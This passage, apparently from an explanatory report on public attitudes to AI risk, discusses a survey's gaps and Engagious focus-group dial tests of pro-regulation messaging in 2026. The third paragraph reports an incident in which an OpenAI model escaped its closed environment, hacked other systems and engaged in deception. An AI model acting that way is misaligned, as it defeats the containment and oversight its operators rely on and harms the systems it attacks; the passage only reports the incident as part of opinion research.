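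The survey had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether the talk displaced concern about them. It also had none about whether respondents intended to act. Agreement that preventing extinction should be a global priority was already so high that it could barely increase.

### From present problems to future ones

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested an argument that combined the two kinds of danger. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage.

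The script began with problems that people already cared about, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then turned to future catastrophes, such as people using AI to gain control over others or AI becoming a threat on its own, and ended with six proposals for regulation. The first round, in July, used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the section on catastrophes. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

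Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that talk of future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

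In this result, present problems made future ones easier to believe, which is nearly the reverse of distraction. The result is also relevant to where people think control ends, because the model in the story already existed and participants did not first have to accept that anyone would build a superintelligence. Many compared the story with films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood.

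Engagious can't be sure that the incident made the difference, because it also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The memo doesn't include the number of participants, any scores or the name of a sponsor. Engagious was evidently looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, since it calls the script for regulation "compelling" and the opposing script's arguments "weak".

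Participants in the first round supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for strict rules, like support for bans in earlier polls, is therefore poor evidence that someone fears superintelligence. For example, a parent may want a kill switch because they worry about the chatbot their child uses.
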